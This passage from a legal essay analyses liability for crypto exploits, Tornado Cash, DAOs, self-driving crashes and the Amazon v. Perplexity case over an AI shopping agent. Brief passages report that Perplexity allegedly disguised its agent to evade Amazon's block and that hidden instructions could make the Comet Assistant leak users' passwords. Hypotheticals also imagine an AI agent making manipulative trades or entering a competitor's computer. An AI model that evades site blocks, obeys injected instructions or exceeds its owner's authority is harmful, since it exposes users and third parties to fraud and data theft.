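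The jurors also heard a dispute about mens rea. Prosecutors said the brothers could be guilty even if they did not know their actions were illegal, which is the usual rule. But fraud requires an intent to deceive, and someone who believes that all the players accept such tricks may not have it. After a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, the jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on November 7, 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). Some jurors had cried and many had not slept, according to DL News.

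Prosecutors asked for a new trial as soon as February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025). It never took place. On November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers of every charge. She found that the false fields were not material because the relay never read them, so they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The money laundering charge failed because without fraud there were no criminal proceeds to launder.

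Clarke's reasoning about the zeros is sound but incomplete. The zeros made the original block invalid, which kept the relay from publishing it before the brothers published theirs, but they did not deceive the relay. The relay relied on the signature, which a validator gives as a commitment to that particular block. If the brothers lied, they probably did so by signing. Clarke seems to answer this with her remarks about a trustless environment, where nobody is entitled to read a promise into a signature.

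An English court might have decided differently. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a dishonest false representation to a machine can be fraud even if it has no effect. A prosecutor would still have to show that the signature or the zeros represented something untrue, but not that the relay relied on it.

The acquittal is final. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has deadlocked, because an appeal could lead only to another trial. Eisenberg's prosecutors could appeal because a jury had already found him guilty, and a higher court could restore that verdict. So no higher court will review Clarke's reading of fraud, and it does not bind other judges.

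### Does the code settle what is allowed?

Supporters of Eisenberg and of the Peraire-Bueno brothers summed up their position as "code is law". The law professor Lawrence Lessig popularized the phrase in 1999, but he meant that software controls what people can do much as law does, and he thought the public should worry about who writes the software. Cryptocurrency traders turned the phrase into a defense. They argue that everyone can read a smart contract before using it, so everyone who uses it accepts whatever it does. On this view, an unexpected result is the user's bad luck or the programmer's mistake, but cannot be a crime.

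Taken literally, this argument would legalize every computer intrusion, because an intrusion succeeds only if the computer's code allows it. Prestel's computer accepted the passwords Schifreen and Gold typed in, and nobody thinks British Telecom had therefore agreed to let them in. A user who reads a smart contract may well accept the risks he can see in it, but it is much harder to believe that he also agrees to lose his deposit to the first person who finds a flaw that he and the programmer both missed.

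Some lawyers still saw support for the defense in these cases. After the brothers' mistrial, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie said the outcome signaled that the argument "has some validity" (Baker McKenzie, *Elizabeth Roper Quoted in Bloomberg Businessweek*, 2025). The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralized finance, filed a brief supporting the brothers' motion for acquittal. When the brothers won, Toon (2026) used the slogan *Code is Law* as the headline.

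The two judges held only that prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, not that code replaces law. Clarke said the question was not whether the brothers had acted morally, "or even whether it violated uncharged crimes" (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). One such crime might be computer intrusion. The brothers exploited a security flaw to obtain information that the relay was built to withhold, which is fairly close to what the CFAA prohibits on the locked-gate view.

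Both judges also relied on the absence of written terms, so a platform can weaken the defense with a single web page on which users promise to repay loans or to publish the blocks they sign. Terms of use helped website owners little under hacking law, but they would help more in a fraud case, because fraud often involves broken promises that the defendant never meant to keep.

In Eisenberg's appeal, prosecutors answered the "code is law" argument by writing that Mango's algorithm was "not meaningfully different" from the programs banks use to approve loans. The analogy is fair as a comparison of software, and it refutes the idea that fraud law can't reach blockchain programs. But people who defraud a bank's program usually enter something false, such as an invented salary, and Eisenberg did not.

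The wholesaler from the earlier examples would be even harder to prosecute if it let its AI agent invest spare cash and the agent discovered and made Eisenberg's sequence of trades on its own. By Subramanian's reasoning, the agent would have made no false statement. No person would have intended the trades, so the case would have both a wording gap and a mens rea gap.

The prosecutors also pointed out that people controlled Mango's algorithm and "could change or pause the platform", as they did after Eisenberg's trades. Courts have given such control much more weight in cases against the makers of smart contracts.

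### Property that nobody can own

Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money came from. A user deposits a fixed sum, say ten ether, into a common pool and receives a secret code. Later she uses the code to withdraw ten ether to a new account, and nobody looking at the ledger can tell which deposit was hers. Some people use it for ordinary privacy. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency, and in August 2022 the U.S. Treasury put Tornado Cash, including its smart contracts, on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use them.

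Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions. The 1977 sanctions statute lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership includes the ability to keep others from using it. Tornado Cash's developers had given up the power to alter or remove the main contracts in 2020, and since then nobody could stop anyone from using them. The court observed that even the sanctions had not kept the North Koreans out.

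The Treasury also argued that its regulations define property to include contracts and services. The judges answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and that these programs had nobody on the other side. They considered the programs tools that people use to provide a service, not services themselves. By contrast, Szabo's vending machine has an owner who fills it, empties it and can unplug it, so a customer who puts in a coin is dealing with the owner. An unchangeable smart contract is like a vending machine that users fill themselves and whose owner has permanently given up control of it.

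The Dutch judges who convicted the dentist had treated electricity as a good partly because people could control it and pass it on. The Fifth Circuit also considered control, but it found that no one could control the smart contracts at issue and held that they were not property. It acknowledged that this left a gap in a law written before the modern internet, and left Congress to fill it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

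### The people who wrote Tornado Cash

*Van Loon* concerned what the Treasury could block, not whether the developers had committed a crime. Prosecutors in New York had charged one of them, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. On August 6, 2025, a jury convicted him of the money-transmitting charge and deadlocked on the other two, according to Venable's *Cryptocurrency Victory Amid a Shifting Political Environment* (2025).

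Storm argued that he could not control who used the mixer. That was largely true of the smart contracts, but he and his partners ran the website through which most people reached the contracts, and they could have changed it, for instance to screen out stolen money more effectively. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) infers that his argument did not persuade the jury. This is plausible for the count on which he was convicted, but jurors give no reasons, and the same argument may have contributed to the deadlock on the two more serious counts.

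Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He said the department would approve no new charges of the kind Storm was convicted on where software is truly decentralized and no third party has custody and control of users' money. The department did not drop Storm's case, and prosecutors asked to retry him on the two deadlocked counts in October 2026. In *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*, yyctrader reports that at a hearing on Storm's motion for acquittal, the defense called his work on the mixer lawful, while prosecutors said he had profited from money laundering.

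In August 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla moved the retrial to April 26, 2027, but had not yet ruled on the motion, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm faces up to five years in prison on the count on which he was convicted. The DeFi Education Fund said it was unclear whether the judge would sentence him before or after the retrial.

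A Dutch court in 's-Hertogenbosch rejected the same argument in May 2024, when it convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Pertsev said the smart contracts ran by themselves and he could do nothing about criminals who used them. The court replied that Tornado Cash worked as its makers had designed it, and that if they had wanted a way to act against abuse, they should have built one in. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left detention under electronic monitoring to prepare his case.

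Under the Dutch court's reasoning, a developer who gives up control remains responsible for having done so. Dutch law supports this conclusion more easily than American law does, because it treats a person who knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result as intending it. The drawback is that giving up control can also protect users. Tornado Cash's users wanted contracts that nobody could change, since anyone able to change them might also be able to take the money. A court therefore has to look at what the makers knew to tell whether they locked the program to protect users or to give themselves an excuse.

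### "Given it all to the community"

In 2021 the founders of bZeroX, a company that ran a platform for trading with borrowed money, transferred control of its smart contracts to a DAO, a "decentralized autonomous organization" whose members make decisions by voting with tokens. One founder, Kyle Kistner, left little doubt about their reasons by telling the members that when regulators asked the company to comply, it could do nothing, because "we've given it all to the community". The DAO later renamed itself Ooki DAO.

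The CFTC believed the platform was offering futures trading illegally. In September 2022 it settled with bZeroX and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO. It had to explain what it was suing, since the DAO had no corporate charter, office or directors. The CFTC compared it to an unincorporated association, the legal category for clubs and other groups formed without registration. It counted as members all the token holders who had voted on how to run the platform. It delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

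In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, Judge William Orrick in San Francisco held in December 2022 that the defendant was the group of people who governed the software, and that they could be sued as a group under that name. Several cryptocurrency groups had objected that the CFTC was suing a piece of technology. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, and in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment that ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and required its website to shut down.

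The analogy to a club is reasonable, because the token holders had joined together to run something and could change how it worked. It also defeated the founders' plan, because they had handed over control without destroying it, and the CFTC could follow it to the new holders. But the case is weaker authority than it looks, since no one argued the other side at the end and Orrick did not decide whether individual voters would have to pay.

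CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from the decision to sue. She objected to defining members by whether they had voted, because someone who voted on a minor matter could be liable while a large holder who never voted would not be. Her objection is especially strong for a member who votes to make the platform obey the law, since under the CFTC's definition that member would have been safer not voting at all.

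### Who can still pull the plug

Courts have good reasons to care about continuing control. A person who cannot stop a program today can hardly be at fault for failing to stop it. Control also shows which of many contributors made the important decisions. Finally, an order to change a program is pointless if nobody can carry it out.

But control also affects guilt in a way that favors people who give it up. The manager in the trading example became guilty when she restarted her agent knowing that it was spoofing. An unchangeable smart contract keeps working without being restarted. If its makers learn a year later that thieves are using it, they have no further decision to make about the contract itself, so their new knowledge cannot combine with a new act to make a crime. Storm was exposed to liability partly because he and his partners were still running a website. A developer who had published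 the same contracts and then walked away would have been harder to convict, even though thieves could have moved the money just as easily.

Developers of AI agents can make the same choice. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can monitor it and switch it off, but one that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot take them back from people who have copied them. If courts ask only who has control now, a company takes on legal risk by keeping an off switch and can avoid that risk by publishing the weights and leaving users without one.

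Courts can avoid much of this by judging the release itself as an act. The dog owner in *Knoller* could not have defended herself by saying she had already let go of the leash. Courts would ask what the developer knew when it gave up control, including how people were already misusing earlier versions. This approach would easily reach Kistner, who had explained his purpose to the members in advance. It would reach few developers of general-purpose agents, because they may foresee that somebody will misuse their product without knowing of any particular crime, and for most serious offenses that kind of foresight is not enough.

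## Automated vehicles: the driver, the maker and the false report

After a crash, companies that test or sell automated cars have usually argued that the human at the wheel should have stopped the car, whereas the developers of Tornado Cash could say that nobody controlled their smart contracts any longer. In two prominent American cases, prosecutors charged the human at the wheel and not the company. Victims and their families have had more success against the companies in civil suits.

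### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds earlier, when she was about 350 feet away. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the crash report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

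| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
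| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the object, it discarded its record of where the object had been, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only after classifying the person as a pedestrian for a while, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

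The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer steer around Herzberg, but it held off braking for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give Vasquez time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. When it ended, the hardest braking the engineers allowed could not have prevented the collision, and they had not programmed the car to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. The car started to slow gently and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

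The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

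The investigators also listed Uber's failings as contributing causes. Its self-driving division had no safety department or full-time safety manager. In the autumn of 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings, although she had completed that route 73 times.

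### One company and two drivers

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another Arizona county. That county's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), replied in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in her one-page letter, which Mukherjee and Chang read as effectively treating the software as incapable of criminal intent.

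That reads a good deal into the letter, and the software's lack of intent would not have settled the matter. Negligent homicide, which prosecutors later charged Vasquez with, does not require intent to kill. Prosecutors could have asked whether Uber's managers were criminally negligent in removing the second operator and delaying the brakes, without attributing any state of mind to the car. The managers would have had a serious defense, because they had given operators three weeks of training and told them to keep their hands close to the wheel and a foot above the brake, and because false alarms are a hazard. But Polk decided eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's safety practices. In September 2020, when those findings were public, prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

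Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because a crash was bound to happen once the company sent her out alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

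In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when it left a freeway near Los Angeles at 74 miles an hour, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Autopilot can keep a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but Tesla tells drivers to supervise it constantly. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that Riad appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in a partially automated car.

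Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He faced more than seven years in prison, but the judge gave him two years of probation. The terms included 90 days of house arrest and a "hospital and morgue program", as CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail* reported. Alcazar Lopez's wife told Carrier Management (2023) that Riad and Tesla should have faced harsher consequences.

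Prosecutors hardly needed an analogy to call Riad a driver. He was not entitled to stop paying attention, and nobody had told him that the car could handle a red light without him. Vasquez is a harder case because Uber had built its car to do all the driving on the test route.

### The nearest human

An ordinary driver who kills someone while watching television is plainly at fault, and Vasquez resembles that driver because she had a wheel and a brake and could have stopped the car. But an ordinary driver also has to steer, which keeps her alert because she will drift out of her lane within seconds if she stops paying attention. A person who supervises a self-driving car can look away for 20 minutes without harm, and every uneventful trip makes it easier to look away on the next one. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and the NTSB described Vasquez's long distraction as a typical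 effect of it. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, discusses whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in that seat to respond instantly.

Madeleine Elish named this pattern in the title of her 2019 article, "Moral Crumple Zones". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force. In a moral crumple zone, a human takes the blame instead of the company behind the machine. Mukherjee and Chang cite her article for the point that liability can fall on the closest person the law can hold responsible, however little that person controlled the machine.

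The prosecutor's "one job" remark is a fair reply in Vasquez's case. Uber had hired her to watch because its software was unfinished. She had agreed to do it, and company rules banned phones. She was more like a lifeguard who watches television while somebody drowns than like a driver. The lifeguard did not put the swimmer in danger, but he had accepted a duty to watch, and few people would excuse him on the ground that the job is usually dull.

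The same comparison also makes Uber look worse. A pool owner who sends home the second lifeguard, knows that the staff watch television on duty and seldom checks on them may also be to blame. Criminal courts don't divide guilt into shares, so convicting the lifeguard would not rule out convicting the owner. Elish's criticism is therefore stronger as an objection to holding only Vasquez responsible than as a defense of her.

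Prosecuting only the operator gives a company a reason to keep someone in the seat and to write down that person's duties clearly. Written rules cost little and make the next operator easier to convict. After the crash, Uber did far more than write rules. It put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away, kept Volvo's emergency brakes on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. No charge against the company had forced these changes, but Arizona's governor had suspended its testing there and federal investigators were examining its practices.

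Businesses that use AI agents can put an employee in Vasquez's position. Suppose the wholesaler has a clerk approve each step its agent takes, 400 times a day. She will soon be clicking "yes" without reading. If one of those clicks lets the agent into a competitor's computer, a prosecutor will find her name in the log. Her defense would be stronger than Vasquez's, because computer intrusion requires intent and she was at worst careless, but the wholesaler could still blame her.

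### Suing the maker

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's limit of 45 miles an hour on that road, and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the T-intersection where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

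Her family and Angulo sued Tesla for selling a car with a defective design. A design defect claim of this kind is a form of strict liability, so they did not have to prove what anyone at Tesla intended. In Florida, plaintiffs can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

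Tesla blamed McGee, as it had blamed drivers in earlier cases. That defense had succeeded in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla had strong evidence for it in this case too. McGee had told the police that he looked down and ran the stop sign, and he admitted that watching for stop signs was his job, not the car's. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. Both sides agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds before it happened.

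The plaintiffs' best evidence concerned what happened before those five seconds. The owner's manual said drivers should use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let them switch it on anywhere, including the unlit two-lane road where McGee crashed. General Motors already sold a rival system that worked only on the roads it was designed for, and the NTSB had urged Tesla in 2017 to add such a limit. The car also monitored whether McGee was paying attention, and shut him out of Autopilot when he ignored its warnings. That had happened 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, the car had already shut him out once, and he was one warning away from a second lockout.

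Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the design claim go to trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla argued that industry guidance for this type of system left drivers to decide where to use it, and that no manufacturer has to build a car that prevents all irresponsible driving. Bloom accepted that manufacturers don't insure people against every accident. But she wrote that an injury can have several legal causes, and that a jury could find that Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee to rely on it too much. She dismissed a claim that Tesla's misleading statements made it liable to the victims, because the victims had never relied on those statements.

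In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, it valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had settled separately. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported, which was more than it would have owed without the punitive damages.

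To award punitive damages against a carmaker in Florida, a jury must find that the company showed a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter" in designing and marketing the car. The jury in the Tesla case needed only clear and convincing evidence, which is less than a criminal conviction requires, and nobody faced prison. But it apparently concluded that Tesla had behaved about as badly as a person who commits manslaughter. Prosecutors in the Herzberg case never asked a jury to decide a similar question about Uber.

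The award could still be reversed on appeal. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The case was still pending there when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla that July. The Chamber objected to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that were not standard in the industry. In early 2025, a Florida appeals court had ruled for Tesla on punitive damages in another Autopilot case. It called Autopilot "state-of-the-art" and saw no proof that Tesla knew the system was likely to kill or seriously injure anyone. Bloom thought the evidence before her was stronger, because Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to suitable roads even though it could have and the NTSB had warned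 it.

WLF (2026), a legal advocacy group that also supports Tesla, warns that awards like this one will discourage companies from developing new safety technology. That is hard to reconcile with the case the jury heard, in which the plaintiffs faulted Tesla for leaving out a restriction that a competitor already offered, not for inventing something. A carmaker can read the verdict as a reason to pay for limits on where the system works, better monitoring of drivers, and a shutout that a driver can't undo by stopping for a moment. A better objection is that Tesla's own monitoring supplied the evidence of McGee's 23 shutouts, so a company that recorded less would have given the plaintiffs less evidence.

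Damages also come late. Tesla recalled its cars in December 2023 over drivers' attention while using Autopilot, after a two-year federal investigation (Fortune, 2023). The recall came more than four years after Benavides Leon's death but 20 months before the verdict. Don Slavik, a lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family in their own suit against Tesla, doubted that one large judgment would change the company, but told Carrier Management that it might make significant changes "after they get hit enough times".

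### What the company tells investigators

Vasquez told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. Records from the streaming service and the tablet contradicted her. Investigators could check her story because other people held the evidence. Checking what the car did was harder, because nearly everything in the timeline of the six seconds before it hit Herzberg came from data that Uber had recorded and handed over.

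At the trial over the Key Largo crash, the plaintiffs said Tesla had withheld Autopilot data from the Florida Highway Patrol, and Marquette Law School notes suggestions in court that the company had deleted data from the crash. Tesla said it had failed to produce some evidence earlier by mistake. Whichever account is right, a company that controls the records of what its software did can make it very hard for a court to decide whether the design was at fault.

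In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who was trapped underneath it after a collision in San Francisco. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the car's sensors had tracked the pedestrian, but its software registered the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, which was its standard routine after a crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company later that month.

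Mukherjee and Chang think that ordinary negligence law is poorly suited to such a crash, because the maker can say that it only built a general-purpose tool. This seems too pessimistic. Engineers chose to make the car pull over after a collision without first checking that nobody was under it, and a jury can judge that choice much as the Florida jury judged Tesla's. A criminal case over the driving would have been far harder, because nobody was in the driver's seat and there was no sign that anyone at Cruise expected this to happen.

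Prosecutors did charge Cruise with filing a false report about the crash. This needed no analogy, because people write reports and a court can ask what those people knew at the time, so the car's lack of a guilty mind does not matter. But the charge punishes the company for misleading the authorities, not for the injury. If Cruise had promptly described everything its car did, it would have committed no reporting offense, and the pedestrian would have been hurt just as badly. The charge gives makers a reason to invest in good records and in people who will report them honestly, but no direct reason to invest in a car that can detect someone underneath it.

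### Replacing the driver

The UK Parliament departed from the analogy to a human driver in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, the person in the driver's seat of a car that is driving itself is a "user in charge" and has immunity for how the car drives. A licensed company answers for the driving instead. The Act also makes it an offense to give false safety information or withhold safety information.

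A company that wants the license has to accept responsibility before anything goes wrong, so the authorities do not have to work out afterward whether to blame engineers, managers or a distracted operator, the question that caused so much trouble in Arizona. Arizona had let Uber test its cars without applying for permission. The NTSB later recommended that the state require an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

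Such an immunity makes sense only for a car that a person can safely stop watching. It would be a poor fit for Riad or McGee, whose cars needed constant supervision. It must also cover the seconds in which control passes from the car to the human. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which switched off Uber's system, and McGee's Autopilot shut itself down about 1.65 seconds before his crash. If the only test were who had control at impact, both of them would count as driving. Companies would then have a strong incentive to design cars that hand over control as soon as a crash looks likely. To avoid this, the immunity has to last until the person has had a realistic chance to take over, which also gives the maker a reason to spend money on early warnings.

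The offenses about safety information cover earlier conduct than the Cruise charge, because a company can mislead a regulator long before a crash. A manager who knows that a car brakes late for people outside crosswalks, and tells the regulator that it doesn't, has the most familiar kind of guilty mind. These offenses are weaker when a company doesn't know about a danger. Uber had recordings of its operators but hardly ever watched them, and a company can't withhold a finding it never made. The offenses therefore work best alongside a duty to test the car and look at the results.

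## Amazon v. Perplexity: the AI agent as a browser

Perplexity, an AI startup, argued that when its AI agent worked inside a customer's Amazon account, the customer was the one using Amazon's website. Tesla similarly argued that the person in the driver's seat, not the carmaker, was to blame when a car on Autopilot crashed. A trial judge rejected Perplexity's argument in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit accepted it in August. According to the law firm WSGR, no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how hacking law applies to AI agents.

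### How Comet shops

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does. It has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that carries out tasks on websites. Suppose a user with an Amazon account asks it to find a kettle:

1. Comet requests a page from Amazon and displays it, like any browser.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with information about what the user wants.
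3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which link to click.
4. The Assistant follows the instruction in the user's browser, which sends the next request to Amazon.

On this account, Perplexity's servers work out the steps but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The appeals judges thought a brief filed by EFF, Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity explained the system most clearly, and their ruling depended on that explanation.

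Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity launched Comet anyway and did not tell Amazon when the Assistant was active. A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a "user-agent string", a short line of text sent with each request. Amazon wanted a string that revealed the Assistant so that it could block the software. Amazon blocked the Assistant for a while without such a string, but it says Perplexity then disguised the software to get around the block.

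Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter on October 31, 2025, and sued four days later under the CFAA and its California counterpart. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported the central accusation, that Perplexity committed computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person. Amazon also pointed to security flaws that researchers at Brave Software and LayerX had found in Comet that year. According to the trade news site PPC Land, these flaws let attackers use hidden instructions to make the Assistant reveal a user's passwords and private data. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's income from advertising and upselling.

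### The visitor told to stay out

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided and depends partly on who seems likely to win. She relied on *Power Ventures*, in which a letter from Facebook ended a company's right to access Facebook, even though users still consented to the access. By this analogy, the Assistant is a friend whom a customer sends to a store that has already banned the friend.

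Chesney accepted that the Assistant had its users' permission and sent their data to Perplexity only to do what they had asked. She still found "strong evidence" of a violation, according to Jones Day (2026), because Perplexity had continued after Amazon's letter. She barred it from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. She refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the order turned out to be wrong.

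About a week later, two Ninth Circuit judges put the order on hold, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported, and it never took effect.

The analogy to *Power Ventures* fits Amazon's account well, because Amazon had repeatedly objected to Perplexity by name and the pages were behind a login, unlike the public profiles in *hiQ*. It fits Perplexity's account less well, because Power Ventures had used Facebook's computers to promote its own website, while the Assistant made purchases its users wanted.

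### The browser a person drives

Perplexity preferred to compare the Assistant with Safari, Apple's browser. With a shopper's permission, Safari can fill in her address and payment details at Amazon's checkout, and nobody thinks Apple has entered Amazon's computers when it does. Amazon answered that an ordinary browser passively displays pages, while the Assistant acts on them. Amazon could also quote Perplexity, which had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026).

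At the hearing in Seattle on June 11, Judge Eric Tung suggested a third analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity her key and Perplexity goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report on Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker said that the 1986 act was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the court, issued on August 4, started from the wording of the CFAA and did not formally choose among the analogies. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and in federal statutes that word covers people and companies but not software. However advanced the Assistant was, Smith wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". So the Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon, which left the user and Perplexity as candidates.

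Smith used *Van Buren*'s definition of access as entering a computer system. Only the user's browser exchanged messages with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, which did not "by themselves" amount to entry. He concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, so Amazon would probably lose its CFAA claim.

That let the court avoid deciding whether Amazon's letter had withdrawn permission. Smith observed that the *Power Ventures* judges had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers, and had spent most of their opinion on authorization. He also considered a 2022 case about a browser extension that only collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. He acknowledged that the Assistant did more than that and that no case about older technology was a perfect match.

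Smith then turned to the rule of lenity, which also applies in civil suits under the CFAA. Before the ruling, Kerr (2026) had described the basic issue in *AI Agents and the CFAA* as whether the AI company commits a federal hacking crime. Smith reasoned that if Perplexity was entering Amazon's computers illegally, users who sent the Assistant there might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. He thought it unlikely that Congress wanted that, and resolved any ambiguity against liability.

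This is a good reason for caution, but the danger to users was probably smaller than it sounds. A person is generally guilty of helping with a crime only if she knows the facts that make it a crime, and few shoppers had read Amazon's letter to Perplexity. A shopper who kept using the agent after Amazon told her directly that it objected would have faced more risk.

The weakest part of the ruling concerns California law, which also covers a person who *causes* unauthorized access. Smith held that the California claim failed along with the federal one because the user was still the person accessing Amazon or causing the access. But if Perplexity's servers work out which link to click, they seem to help cause what Amazon's computers receive. More than one person can cause the same event, as the judge in the Key Largo crash case pointed out about Tesla and the driver.

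### Amazon's best argument

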